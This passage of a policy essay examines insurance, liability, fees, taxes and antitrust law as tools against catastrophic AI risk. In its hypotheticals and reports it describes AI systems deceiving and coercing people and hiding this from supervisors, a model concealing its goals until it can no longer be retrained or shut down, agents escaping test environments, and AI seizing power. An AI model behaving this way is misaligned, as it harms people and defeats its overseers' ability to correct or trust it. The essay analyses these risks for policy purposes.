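| The government, for a premium that falls from $200 million to $100 million with the safeguard | $150 million | Yes |

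A free backstop does the most harm when developers could have paid for the whole accident themselves, because it removes their financial reason to be careful. If they could not have paid anyway, the backstop compensates victims without changing the developers' incentives. As with private insurance, charging a premium helps only if the premium depends on what the developers do.

The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance. It protects taxpayers through later surcharges, but these fall on commercial policyholders in general, including those that declined terrorism cover. If an AI backstop copied this rule, a bakery might pay a surcharge on its fire insurance because of an accident at OpenAI. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the terrorism programme is in practice a subsidy and cites evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

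In the example, the developers skip the safeguard every year because they expect the government to pay, so the public bears the extra risk even in years without an accident. CSIS, which favours preparing a backstop for AI, is therefore wrong to argue that the backstop will cost nothing if the private market copes without it and it never pays out.

One protection is to have the government pay only after a large amount of the industry's own money has been used up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* outlines an arrangement in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million of a loss and an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions, according to CSIS. If the developers' pool covered the full $30 billion in the example, they would save $150 million a year by requiring the safeguard, even with a free government backstop above the pool. But five developers would have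 to raise the money for that pool, and they would still have too little reason to prevent accidents that cost more than $30 billion.

The other protection is to charge for the backstop according to risk. Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026) propose this for climate disasters, through a federal reinsurer called US Re. It would use the government's ability to borrow cheaply to reduce the cost of covering catastrophes, but its prices would still give people a reason to prepare for them. Borrowing would help with AI too, because a government can pay for a disaster when it happens and recover the money over decades, so it does not need to keep $30 billion in reserve every year.

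A government has no special ability to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, so it would struggle to set the right premium. Still, a rough premium could improve on a free backstop. In the example, the safeguard saves the developers $50 million a year before any discount, so a discount of just over $30 million would make it worthwhile. The government could offer the discount for a few safeguards that auditors can check, such as sealed test environments, without knowing the exact risk. It would also have to refuse free help to developers that stayed out of the scheme, since a developer that expects a rescue anyway has little reason to pay.

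## Why existential risk cannot be insured, and what can be done instead

More capital, more reinsurance or a government backstop would let a mutual pay for larger catastrophes, but not for extinction. A mutual could still reduce the risk of extinction if the safeguards it required against insurable accidents also helped prevent it. Where they didn't, governments would have to charge developers for the risk in some other way or forbid the activities that create it.

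### Why premiums leave extinction out

An insurer bases a premium mainly on the claims it expects to pay. After human extinction there would be no claimant, no court to order payment and no insurer to make it. The expected payout for extinction is therefore zero, however likely extinction is. Two developers whose other risks were equal would pay the same premium, even if one had a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance.

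A policy might pay a little if extinction came slowly. For example, people would file claims in the first months of an engineered virus that took two years to kill everyone. But the insurer could owe just as much for a virus that killed ten million people and then died out, so the premium would include nothing extra for the deaths of everyone else.

A law that required developers to insure against extinction would achieve nothing by itself. An insurer could sell a trillion dollars of extinction cover for a tiny premium, because it would never have to pay out.

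Suppose a developer is fully insured against a $100 billion loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year. There is a separate 1% chance each year that its systems cause human extinction. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would cut the chance of the insured loss to 0.9% and halve the chance of extinction. Expected claims would fall from $1 billion to $0.9 billion a year, so the premium would fall by $0.1 billion. The precaution would cost $0.9 billion a year more than it saved in premiums or claims, so a developer that looked only at its premium would decline it, and a mutual would have no financial reason to require it.

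Society should want the precaution on almost any valuation of human survival. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), host Daniel Filan notes that American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. But the precaution would be worth its cost even if extinction counted as a loss of just over $180 billion, the value of 18,000 lives.

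Extinction would also kill the developer's owners and make their shares worthless, so they have some reason to be careful even without insurance. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, according to Trout. In the example, the precaution would reduce the expected losses of the owners of a company worth that much by $1.5 billion a year, so they would pay for it if they believed the 1% estimate.

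This self-interest is much weaker when the risk is small. Weil imagines a system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of earning $100 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the system's expected harm is $80 billion, which exceeds its expected gain of $50 billion. The owners of the $300 billion company would face an expected loss of $300,000 in share value and a one-in-a-million chance of their own deaths, and many would accept that gamble.

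### What would survive a collapse or a loss of control

Some existential catastrophes would leave people alive, so it is less obvious that nobody could collect on a policy.

| Outcome | Who could claim | Who could enforce payment | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes, but people still run society | The victims | Courts | What it buys now |
| AI systems control the courts and banks | People, if the systems allow it | Only the systems in control | Whatever those systems allow |
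| Civilisation collapses permanently | The survivors | Nobody | Little or nothing |
| Humanity dies out | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |

Even if the survivors of a permanent collapse could find a court to enforce their policies, an insurer would have little to pay them with. Its assets are largely bonds, shares and bank deposits, which are claims on governments and companies that would no longer exist. A mutual could in principle promise seed, fuel or medicine instead of money, since these would still be useful. But someone would have to guard and deliver them without a working economy, and hungry survivors would take what they could reach whether or not they held a policy, so such a store would be disaster preparation more than insurance. If the collapse spared some countries, insurers there might still pay and courts there might still enforce claims.

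"Loss of control" can describe very different outcomes. If an AI system copied itself onto servers around the world and committed crimes, its developer would have lost control of it, but victims could still sue and insurers could still pay. If AI systems took over the courts and banks, money might still buy food, but any payout would need the permission of the systems that had caused the harm. An insurer would have no basis for pricing that risk. Money would also be a poor remedy for people who had lost the power to decide their own future. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists enslavement by AI alongside extinction as an outcome after which nobody could bring a lawsuit.

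### When preventing smaller accidents also prevents extinction

Trout argues cautiously that insurance could still reduce the risk of extinction. He expects work on preventing survivable catastrophes to reduce existential risk too, to the extent that the two kinds of catastrophe are correlated.

The agents that hacked into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment and did limited damage. A far more capable system might escape through the same kind of gap and do much more. If an insurer made developers close such containment gaps to avoid modest claims, it would also make the worse escape less likely.

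The developer in the earlier example has a 1% chance of a $100 billion insured loss and a 1% chance of causing extinction. Suppose escapes from test environments account for 80% of the insured risk and half of the extinction risk, and better containment would halve the number of escapes at a cost of $0.3 billion a year. The chance of the insured loss would fall to 0.6%. That would cut the insurer's expected losses by $0.4 billion a year, so it would gain by requiring the work. The same work would cut the chance of extinction by a quarter, to 0.75%, even though the premium doesn't include that risk.

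For this to work, small and large disasters must share a cause, and the precautions that insurers demand must act on that cause. Even if more capable models cause both more ordinary accidents and a greater risk of extinction, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice would not stop an advanced model from seizing a data centre. The precaution must also reduce insured losses by more than it costs. If better containment cost $0.5 billion instead of $0.3 billion, the insurer would no longer gain by demanding it, even though it would reduce the risk of extinction just as much.

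The overlap is probably largest for safeguards against biological weapons. A control that stops a customer from designing a dangerous virus works regardless of how many people the virus would have killed. The overlap is probably also large for measures that protect model weights from theft or contain agents during tests.

The overlap could disappear for a model that behaves well until it is powerful. Such a model might have goals its developer never intended, but behave as the developer wants while the developer can still retrain it or shut it down. It would cause no small accidents, so there would be no claims. Its premium might even fall as its safety record grew longer, while the model became more dangerous.

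When Filan raised this possibility on AXRP, Weil replied that some dangerous systems would probably reveal themselves early. A system might pursue a narrow goal even if it would be caught afterward, or it might try to seize power too soon because its developer could change its goals if it waited. Even if one model gave no warning, a slightly different version might fail visibly. Weil was still uncertain how many warnings there would be. An insurer could not tell from a clean record whether a model was safe or waiting to cause harm.

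Insurance might also draw effort away from the work that matters most for preventing extinction. Suppose a developer has 50 researchers working on accidents that lead to claims and another 50 studying whether advanced models conceal their goals. If only the first group's work earns a discount on premiums, the developer has a financial reason to move researchers from the second group to the first, which could reduce claims while raising the chance of extinction.

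Finally, safer systems may encourage developers to run more of them. If better containment halved the danger of each training run but made developers confident enough to do three times as many, the total danger would rise by half. An insurer would charge for the added risk of insured losses, but its premiums would not reflect the added risk of extinction.

### Weil's punitive damages

A charge for extinction risk can influence a developer only if the developer pays it before extinction occurs. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting that charge through lawsuits over smaller accidents.

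Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the harm a victim has suffered. Punitive damages come on top of these. Weil would use them when an accident could easily have gone much worse, and would base them on the disaster that might have happened. His example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) works as follows:

1. A company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors.
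2. The drug harms 100 participants, who each suffer a loss of $100,000. Compensatory damages come to $10 million.
3. The court finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that catastrophe was $2 billion.
4. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000, so the companies responsible also pay the $2 billion.

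The participants get far more than they lost because the awards are meant to make developers pay for the risk they create. Developers who expect such awards have a reason to make their systems safer before anything goes wrong, so in principle the rule could work even if no award were ever made.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

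S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, such as the $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total expected harm from accidents small enough to compensate. EP measures how closely preventing the plaintiff's injury is linked to preventing the uninsurable disaster. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this figure across all compensable harms.

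Without this last part of the formula, a developer could prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits and leave the larger danger alone. Suppose the $2 billion system also gave wrong answers about drug doses, causing $10 million of harm. If EP is 1 for the deceived participants and 0.2 for the people who received wrong answers, the average is 0.6. The deceived group would receive about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the other group about $0.33 billion. The developer would then have a stronger reason to deal with deception than with ordinary mistakes.

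Weil recognises that developers might still remove the warning signs while doing little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The formula reduces this danger only as far as a court can estimate EP, and nobody has measured EP for any AI system.

Weil is also inconsistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually caused. Suppose the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in a way that led to a lawsuit. If CT is the actual $10 million, the punitive damages total $2 billion, but the developer has a 90% chance of paying nothing. It expects to pay only $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. If CT is the expected harm of $1 million, the damages rise to $20 billion, which gives the right incentive on average. But many developers could not pay that much, so part of the award would not deter them.

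The same difficulty is far worse for extinction. If the loss of everyone alive today is valued at $80,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify punitive damages of $80 billion, and the 1% chance in the insurance example would justify $800 trillion. Trout puts the surplus that supports all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion. No court could collect more than a tiny part of an $800 trillion award. The threat might still make a developer careful, since one near miss could bankrupt it, but it would deter a 1% chance of extinction no more strongly than a much smaller chance with damages that would also bankrupt the company.

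Weil favours compulsory liability insurance, with required coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. If the policy covered punitive damages, the insurer would have its own money at stake in near misses. In the earlier example of a five-member mutual with a $1 billion retention, a $2 billion award against one member would cost the other four $200 million each. Members would then have a reason to look for deceptive models at one another's companies, a reason they lack when they share only compensatory damages.

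### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

Trout criticised Weil's proposal in his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks. Weil has answered most of the same points when responding to other critics.

Trout doubts that American courts would accept the idea. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the constitutional right to due process limits how far these damages can exceed the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen. Weil agrees that courts are unlikely to adopt the idea. Two economists, Polinsky and Shavell, argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape paying, but courts never adopted their approach.

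Weil would therefore prefer legislation, which could also answer part of the constitutional objection by warning developers in advance. Legislators have shown little interest in penalties of this size. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, California's 2025 law on frontier AI limits financial penalties to $1 million. Weil has continued to make the case, including in a February talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Harvard Law School, 2026).

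Trout also thinks it may be hard to find accidents that are correlated with uninsurable risks. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that his method would not work for dangers that rarely produce warnings. Ordinary insurance has the same weakness, although punitive damages would make much better use of the warnings that do occur.

Another objection is that juries would produce erratic estimates and ignore much of the available information. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a system failed. The jury should still judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known beforehand. Safety researchers could help by testing how likely a model is to be capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and how likely it is to do so if it can. If those chances were 10% and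 0.1%, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, it would add $100 million to N.

Weil adds in AXRP that random errors in jury awards matter little if the awards are right on average, but this is true only for developers that can pay even the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but juries are equally likely to award $0.2 billion or $3.8 billion. A company with $2 billion would lose either $0.2 billion or everything it has, an average of $1.1 billion. The juries' errors would remove almost half of its incentive to be careful.

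Trout's final objection is that the threat of damages gives developers little guidance on which dangers to fix, so they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Weil thinks the companies know far more than regulators about how to make their systems safer, and that liability would push them to look for new methods. But they would also look for new legal defences, which may protect them more reliably than research on a problem nobody knows how to solve.

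Weil's scheme relies on strict, or no-fault, liability. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. That concern is serious for ordinary accidents, but it has less force against a measure that would substantially reduce the chance of extinction.

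### Trout's compulsory fees

Trout proposes that developers pay the government before they train a dangerous model. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would be compulsory for any developer whose training run used more than a set amount of effective compute (the number of calculations, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters too large for private insurance.

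A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts every year about how likely each one is. It would then charge a fee for each training run. If experts thought a run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, for example, the fee would be $1 billion.

Only the fee matters in the case of extinction. Trout later described the fee as effectively a Pigouvian tax, a tax that makes people pay for the harm they impose on others.

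Trout criticises the fee that the American government used to charge for its nuclear indemnities, which was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. Owners could reduce the fee only by choosing a smaller plant, and running a plant more safely did not lower it. But Trout recommends that his own fee depend on effective compute, and his sample survey question is about "an AI trained on compute x". Two developers that used the same amount of compute would then pay the same fee, even if only one had good safeguards. He also mentions setting a separate fee for each developer, which would solve this problem, but the experts would need to know each developer's safeguards.

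Trout would spend some of the money on safety research and let developers help choose the projects through quadratic financing. The government adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total to decide how much the project receives. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. This favours research that several companies find useful. Trout warns that contributors could collude to get more public money. A mutual's members would already be meeting regularly, which could make collusion easier.

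### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Developers answering the survey want to report low risks to keep their fees low, and independent experts may not put much effort into their answers. Forecasting contests normally address these problems by rewarding accurate predictions, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Trout therefore proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec published in 2004. It can reward experts immediately because their scores depend only on the group's answers.

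Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will choose each option. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

Answer score = log (actual share of answers / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Experts also earn points for predicting the group's answers accurately. The table shows how the answer score might work when experts estimate the chance that a training run causes a disaster.

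| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 40% | −0.22 |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 1 in 100 | 20% | 30% | +0.41 |

The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results might expect 35% of the group to answer "above 1 in 100", because others may have seen similar results. An expert who has seen only reassuring results might predict 10%. The average prediction will therefore probably be below 35%. The worried expert expects her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, so it should earn her the best score.

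She should answer honestly only if she thinks most other people will too. Trout would therefore make sure most of the experts were independent of the developers. Because developers want low fees, he would either offer very large rewards for good scores or leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its rivals' fees, which removes its reason to understate the risk but may give it a reason to exaggerate. Developers could also agree to report low risks for one another, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

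The method also needs people to base their predictions on what they privately know, so Trout would forbid participants to run their own surveys just before the official one. But experts could still use public estimates to guess how the others will answer, without revealing anything new. Trout cites a published survey of thousands of AI researchers, and some prominent experts have announced their estimates. According to Trout, Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that artificial general intelligence leads to human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%.

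Even if the method worked perfectly, it would produce only honest opinions. If the experts all misunderstood how a dangerous model would behave, the method would reward them for agreeing on the mistake. Trout says that the available studies fit the theory but that the method needs more testing. No study could check the method's estimates of the chance of extinction against how often extinction happens.

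### Risk taxes

A simpler option is for a government to tax training runs without indemnifying anybody. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, thinks a tax suits AI less well. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, so a government knows what to tax, but two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. It is also almost impossible to trace one person's losses to one company's emissions, whereas he expects that victims of AI will often be able to identify the system that harmed them.

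A flat tax on computing power would reduce the number of large training runs, but it would not give the developer in the insurance example a reason to take its $1 billion precaution, because the developer would owe the same tax either way. To create that incentive, the tax would have to fall when the developer took the precaution. If the government valued extinction at $200 billion, the precaution would cut the tax from $2 billion to $1 billion a year. Together with the $0.1 billion saving on its premium, the developer would save $1.1 billion, slightly more than the precaution costs.

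That valuation is absurdly low, but a realistic one would make the tax impossible to pay. Even at $10 trillion, a tiny fraction of $80,000 trillion, the developer would owe $100 billion a year without the precaution and $50 billion with it. A government could choose a low valuation so that developers could afford the tax, but they would then refuse more expensive precautions that were still well worth taking. At the $200 billion valuation, a precaution that cost $2 billion and reduced both risks by the same amount would cost the developer more than it saved.

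Part of the tax could go back to developers in equal payments. A developer with average risk would pay nothing overall, safer ones would gain, and more dangerous ones would lose. This would preserve the reward for taking precautions but do less to discourage developers from building dangerous systems in the first place.

### Prohibition

If a tax that reflected a model's danger would stop a developer from training it, a government could forbid the training instead. The government would not need to work out the exact tax, but it would still have to decide which systems were too dangerous.

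If extinction is valued as a loss of $80,000 trillion, a system with expected benefits of $100 billion would be worth banning when its chance of causing extinction was more than about one in 800,000. People who think the chance is one in a billion would therefore allow the system, while people who think it is one in a hundred would ban it, and neither a survey nor a jury is likely to settle the disagreement. A government can lift an unnecessary ban after losing some years of benefits, but it cannot correct a tax that was too low after extinction has occurred.

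Weil argues that regulators cannot write rules that would make highly capable AI safe, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe. He makes an exception for a global ban on models above a certain level of capability, but he doubts that the United States would adopt one and thinks it would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide. A ban in one country could move AI development to another. Taxes and liability have the same weakness, though treaties could reduce it by having countries enforce one another's court judgments.

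Governments may also build frontier models themselves or take over the companies that do. A state would then be paying the tax to itself, and the law often protects it from lawsuits. Officials tend to care more about political consequences than financial ones, so Weil expects liability to have little effect on them. Only limits on what the state may do would constrain such a project.

Without a government ban, the members of a mutual could still agree not to train certain kinds of model and make that a condition of coverage. Each might accept the limit if it were sure its rivals would too. But antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like this, in which competitors hold back a product.

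## Antitrust limits on safety agreements between AI developers

The fourth premise in the case for a mutual is that the law permits it. American antitrust law distinguishes sharply between sharing information, setting minimum standards, penalising members and holding back models. The separate protection for insurers matters only where general antitrust law would otherwise prohibit what the mutual does.

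### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers each overpaid by $1 a month for six months because developers had agreed to hold back better models. The subscribers would have lost $120 million, and the developers would owe them $360 million.

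Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. If OpenAI delays a model for a year and Google sees this and decides to wait too, neither breaks the law. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that gets close to building artificial general intelligence first. This is one company's policy, not an agreement, but it would become one if OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated which of them would stop and when.

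Courts condemn some agreements outright (per se, in legal terms) without examining their effects. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, these include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. Suppose four developers agree to run the same test for biological weapons capabilities before they release a model, and a customer sues:

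1. The customer must show that the agreement harms competition, for example by delaying new models.
2. The developers must then show that it also helps competition, perhaps because hospitals buy more AI services when they can compare the safety of different models.
3. The customer can still win by showing that the developers could have achieved this benefit with less harm to competition, for example by publishing test results without delaying any releases.

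Safety counts at the second step only if it makes the market work better. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price. It argued that low bids would lead to shoddy designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided that competition generally improves safety as well as price. The society therefore could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

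The argument for a joint slowdown in AI development is very similar, since it holds that competition makes developers careless. Developers could reply that competition does little for outsiders, who would suffer much of the harm from an AI catastrophe. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court knew that public safety was at stake in that case.

Good motives are not much of a defense either. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. Higher fees might have given the defendants better lawyers, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal outright.

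### Joint standards, shared information and boycotts

Courts usually judge joint technical standards under the rule of reason, because standards can help buyers and make products work together. The main danger is that some companies will use a standard to keep out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the national electrical code and vote against allowing plastic pipes. The proposal to allow them lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the largest steel pipe maker could be liable. The Court was more favourable to safety standards based on expert judgment and set through procedures that prevent members' commercial interests from biasing the result.

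A mutual could face the same problem if three members outvoted a rival and banned the release of model weights, as in the earlier example. The ban might improve safety, but the rival could point out that the three companies stood to gain its customers.

Competitors can break antitrust law by sharing information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what they had recently charged particular customers. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the exchange tended to keep prices from falling. Sharing current, private information about prices, output or business plans carries the most risk.

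Using an intermediary does not remove this risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a federal appeals court's decision in July to revive a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels. The hotels allegedly fixed room rates by giving private data to the same pricing software, knowing that their rivals did so too, and largely following its recommendations. In 2025 another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar Las Vegas case. A mutual's staff would also receive private information from competitors. They could warn members about a faulty safeguard fairly safely, but telling Google when OpenAI planned to release its next model would be much riskier.

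A group boycott is an agreement between companies not to deal with another company. The most relevant case for a mutual is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), in which a buying cooperative owned by about a hundred office-supply retailers expelled one of them without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because a cooperative needs rules and a way to enforce them. It said courts should treat an expulsion that way only if the cooperative has market power or controls something businesses need to compete.

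A voluntary AI mutual would have a reasonable defence against an antitrust claim by an expelled developer if the developer could buy cover elsewhere or operate without it. If insurance were mandatory and the developer had nowhere else to buy it, its case would be much stronger, especially if the mutual had expelled it without a hearing.

### Safety agreements from least to most exposed

The table applies these rules to agreements that AI developers might make.

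| Agreement | Example | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | OpenAI tells Anthropic how hackers got past its filters | Usually lawful if the information is technical |
| Common tests | Developers use the same test for biological weapons capabilities | Rule of reason; low risk if each decides for itself what to do about the results |
| A shared minimum standard | Every developer promises to seal its test environments | Rule of reason; risk depends on who sets the standard and how much it restricts competition |
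| Refusing to deal with those who fail it | Developers jointly deny a rival the certificate that customers demand | Rule of reason, or outright condemnation if they control something essential |
| Delaying releases or slowing training | Developers all wait six months before training larger models | High risk of outright condemnation as a limit on output |

Similarly, an analysis on the legal website Mondaq compares exchanging incident reports and defensive techniques to lawful cybersecurity cooperation, but warns that talks about release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation come closer to restricting competition.

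A safety standard can also delay releases. If every model must pass a safety test before release, one developer may wait two months while a better-prepared rival waits only two weeks, so developers still compete and have a reason to make safe models quickly. If they all agree to wait six months regardless of the test results, being better prepared gives them no advantage. A court would find this fixed delay much harder to accept than the testing requirement.

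Holland & Knight also thinks wording matters. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" looks much worse than a plan to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But careful wording would not protect developers whose private messages showed that they had also agreed on the timetable.

The ban on joint delays can also protect safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without a trial. Antitrust law would also discourage a mutual's members from agreeing to limit their safeguards to reduce negligence claims.

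### The call for pacing in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. His first step, putting independent evaluators inside each company, requires no agreement between competitors, but his second does. Holland & Knight describes possible checkpoints at which a model that had gained a dangerous capability would have to meet certain safety requirements before its developer could continue. Amodei also suggested that companies might limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, and their use of AI to improve AI.

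Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The government would not need to take part in those conversations.

If the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission gave developers a waiver, that agency would be promising not to sue, but customers still could. Only Congress can create an exemption that binds the courts. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged a scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September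 agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. President Trump's support for the accord does not exempt what they agree at those meetings from antitrust law.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements in which Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, that described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

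The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety reasons, but they object to competitors deciding together "that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court rejected almost exactly that argument in the engineers' case.

Subscribers to AI services who sue may find it hard to prove that the developers made an agreement. Executives can praise the same idea without committing their companies to anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to describe facts that suggest more than independent decisions. Subscribers must also show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which customers accused Google of holding back innovation in search engines. A judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers to AI services would likewise have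 to show that the companies would have released better models, or charged less, without the alleged agreement.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal. He compared these talks to safety cooperation between airlines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

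OpenAI is probably right if the talks are about tests, threats and safeguards. Its position is compatible with Amodei's, because he wanted legal help for forms of pacing that go further than such talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

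### Who opposes an exemption

The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. A moat, in this sense, is anything that protects established companies from new competitors. Mondaq reports his remark along with statements from three other current and former officials:

- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products and make no exception for AI.
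- Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law allows cooperation on safety. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate work together on safety and security.

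Officials from both administrations are therefore sceptical of an exemption. Their statements should reassure developers that want to share threat data, but offer little reassurance to those that want to slow down together. Kanter's claim that companies can make safe products without coordinating also does not address part of Amodei's concern, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its market to a less careful one.

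Ferguson objected specifically to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. A slowdown that applied only to the companies that agreed to it would give outsiders a chance to catch up, so it would do little to protect those companies from competition. The risk to competition is greater if they also help write rules that everyone must follow, because they could then slow their own work while making it harder for new companies to enter the market.

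aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article without a named author, makes a similar point about standards. A company that helps decide how safe a model must be can affect whether a competitor's model reaches the market, and when. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". The critics' concern is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because an exemption would protect less sincere executives too.

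Supporters of more protection reply that legal uncertainty already discourages useful cooperation. Anthropic has asked regulators to publish guidance on which kinds of safety coordination they permit, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination*. Just Security gives the example of adversarial distillation, in which outsiders send a model large numbers of queries to copy its abilities. It argues that American developers have not coordinated a response partly because they fear antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum has organised some information sharing, but no start-ups or other small companies belong to it.

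The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on 17 November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought regulators should not weigh safety against competition, partly because *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may forbid it. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the panel, so these views may not be representative of antitrust experts generally.

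### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want Congress to create a limited exemption. Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar one in June 2026 as a change to the annual defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks submitted their own amendment to the Senate defence bill on 13 July, and the Congressional Record (2026) gives its text. It would allow two kinds of cooperation:

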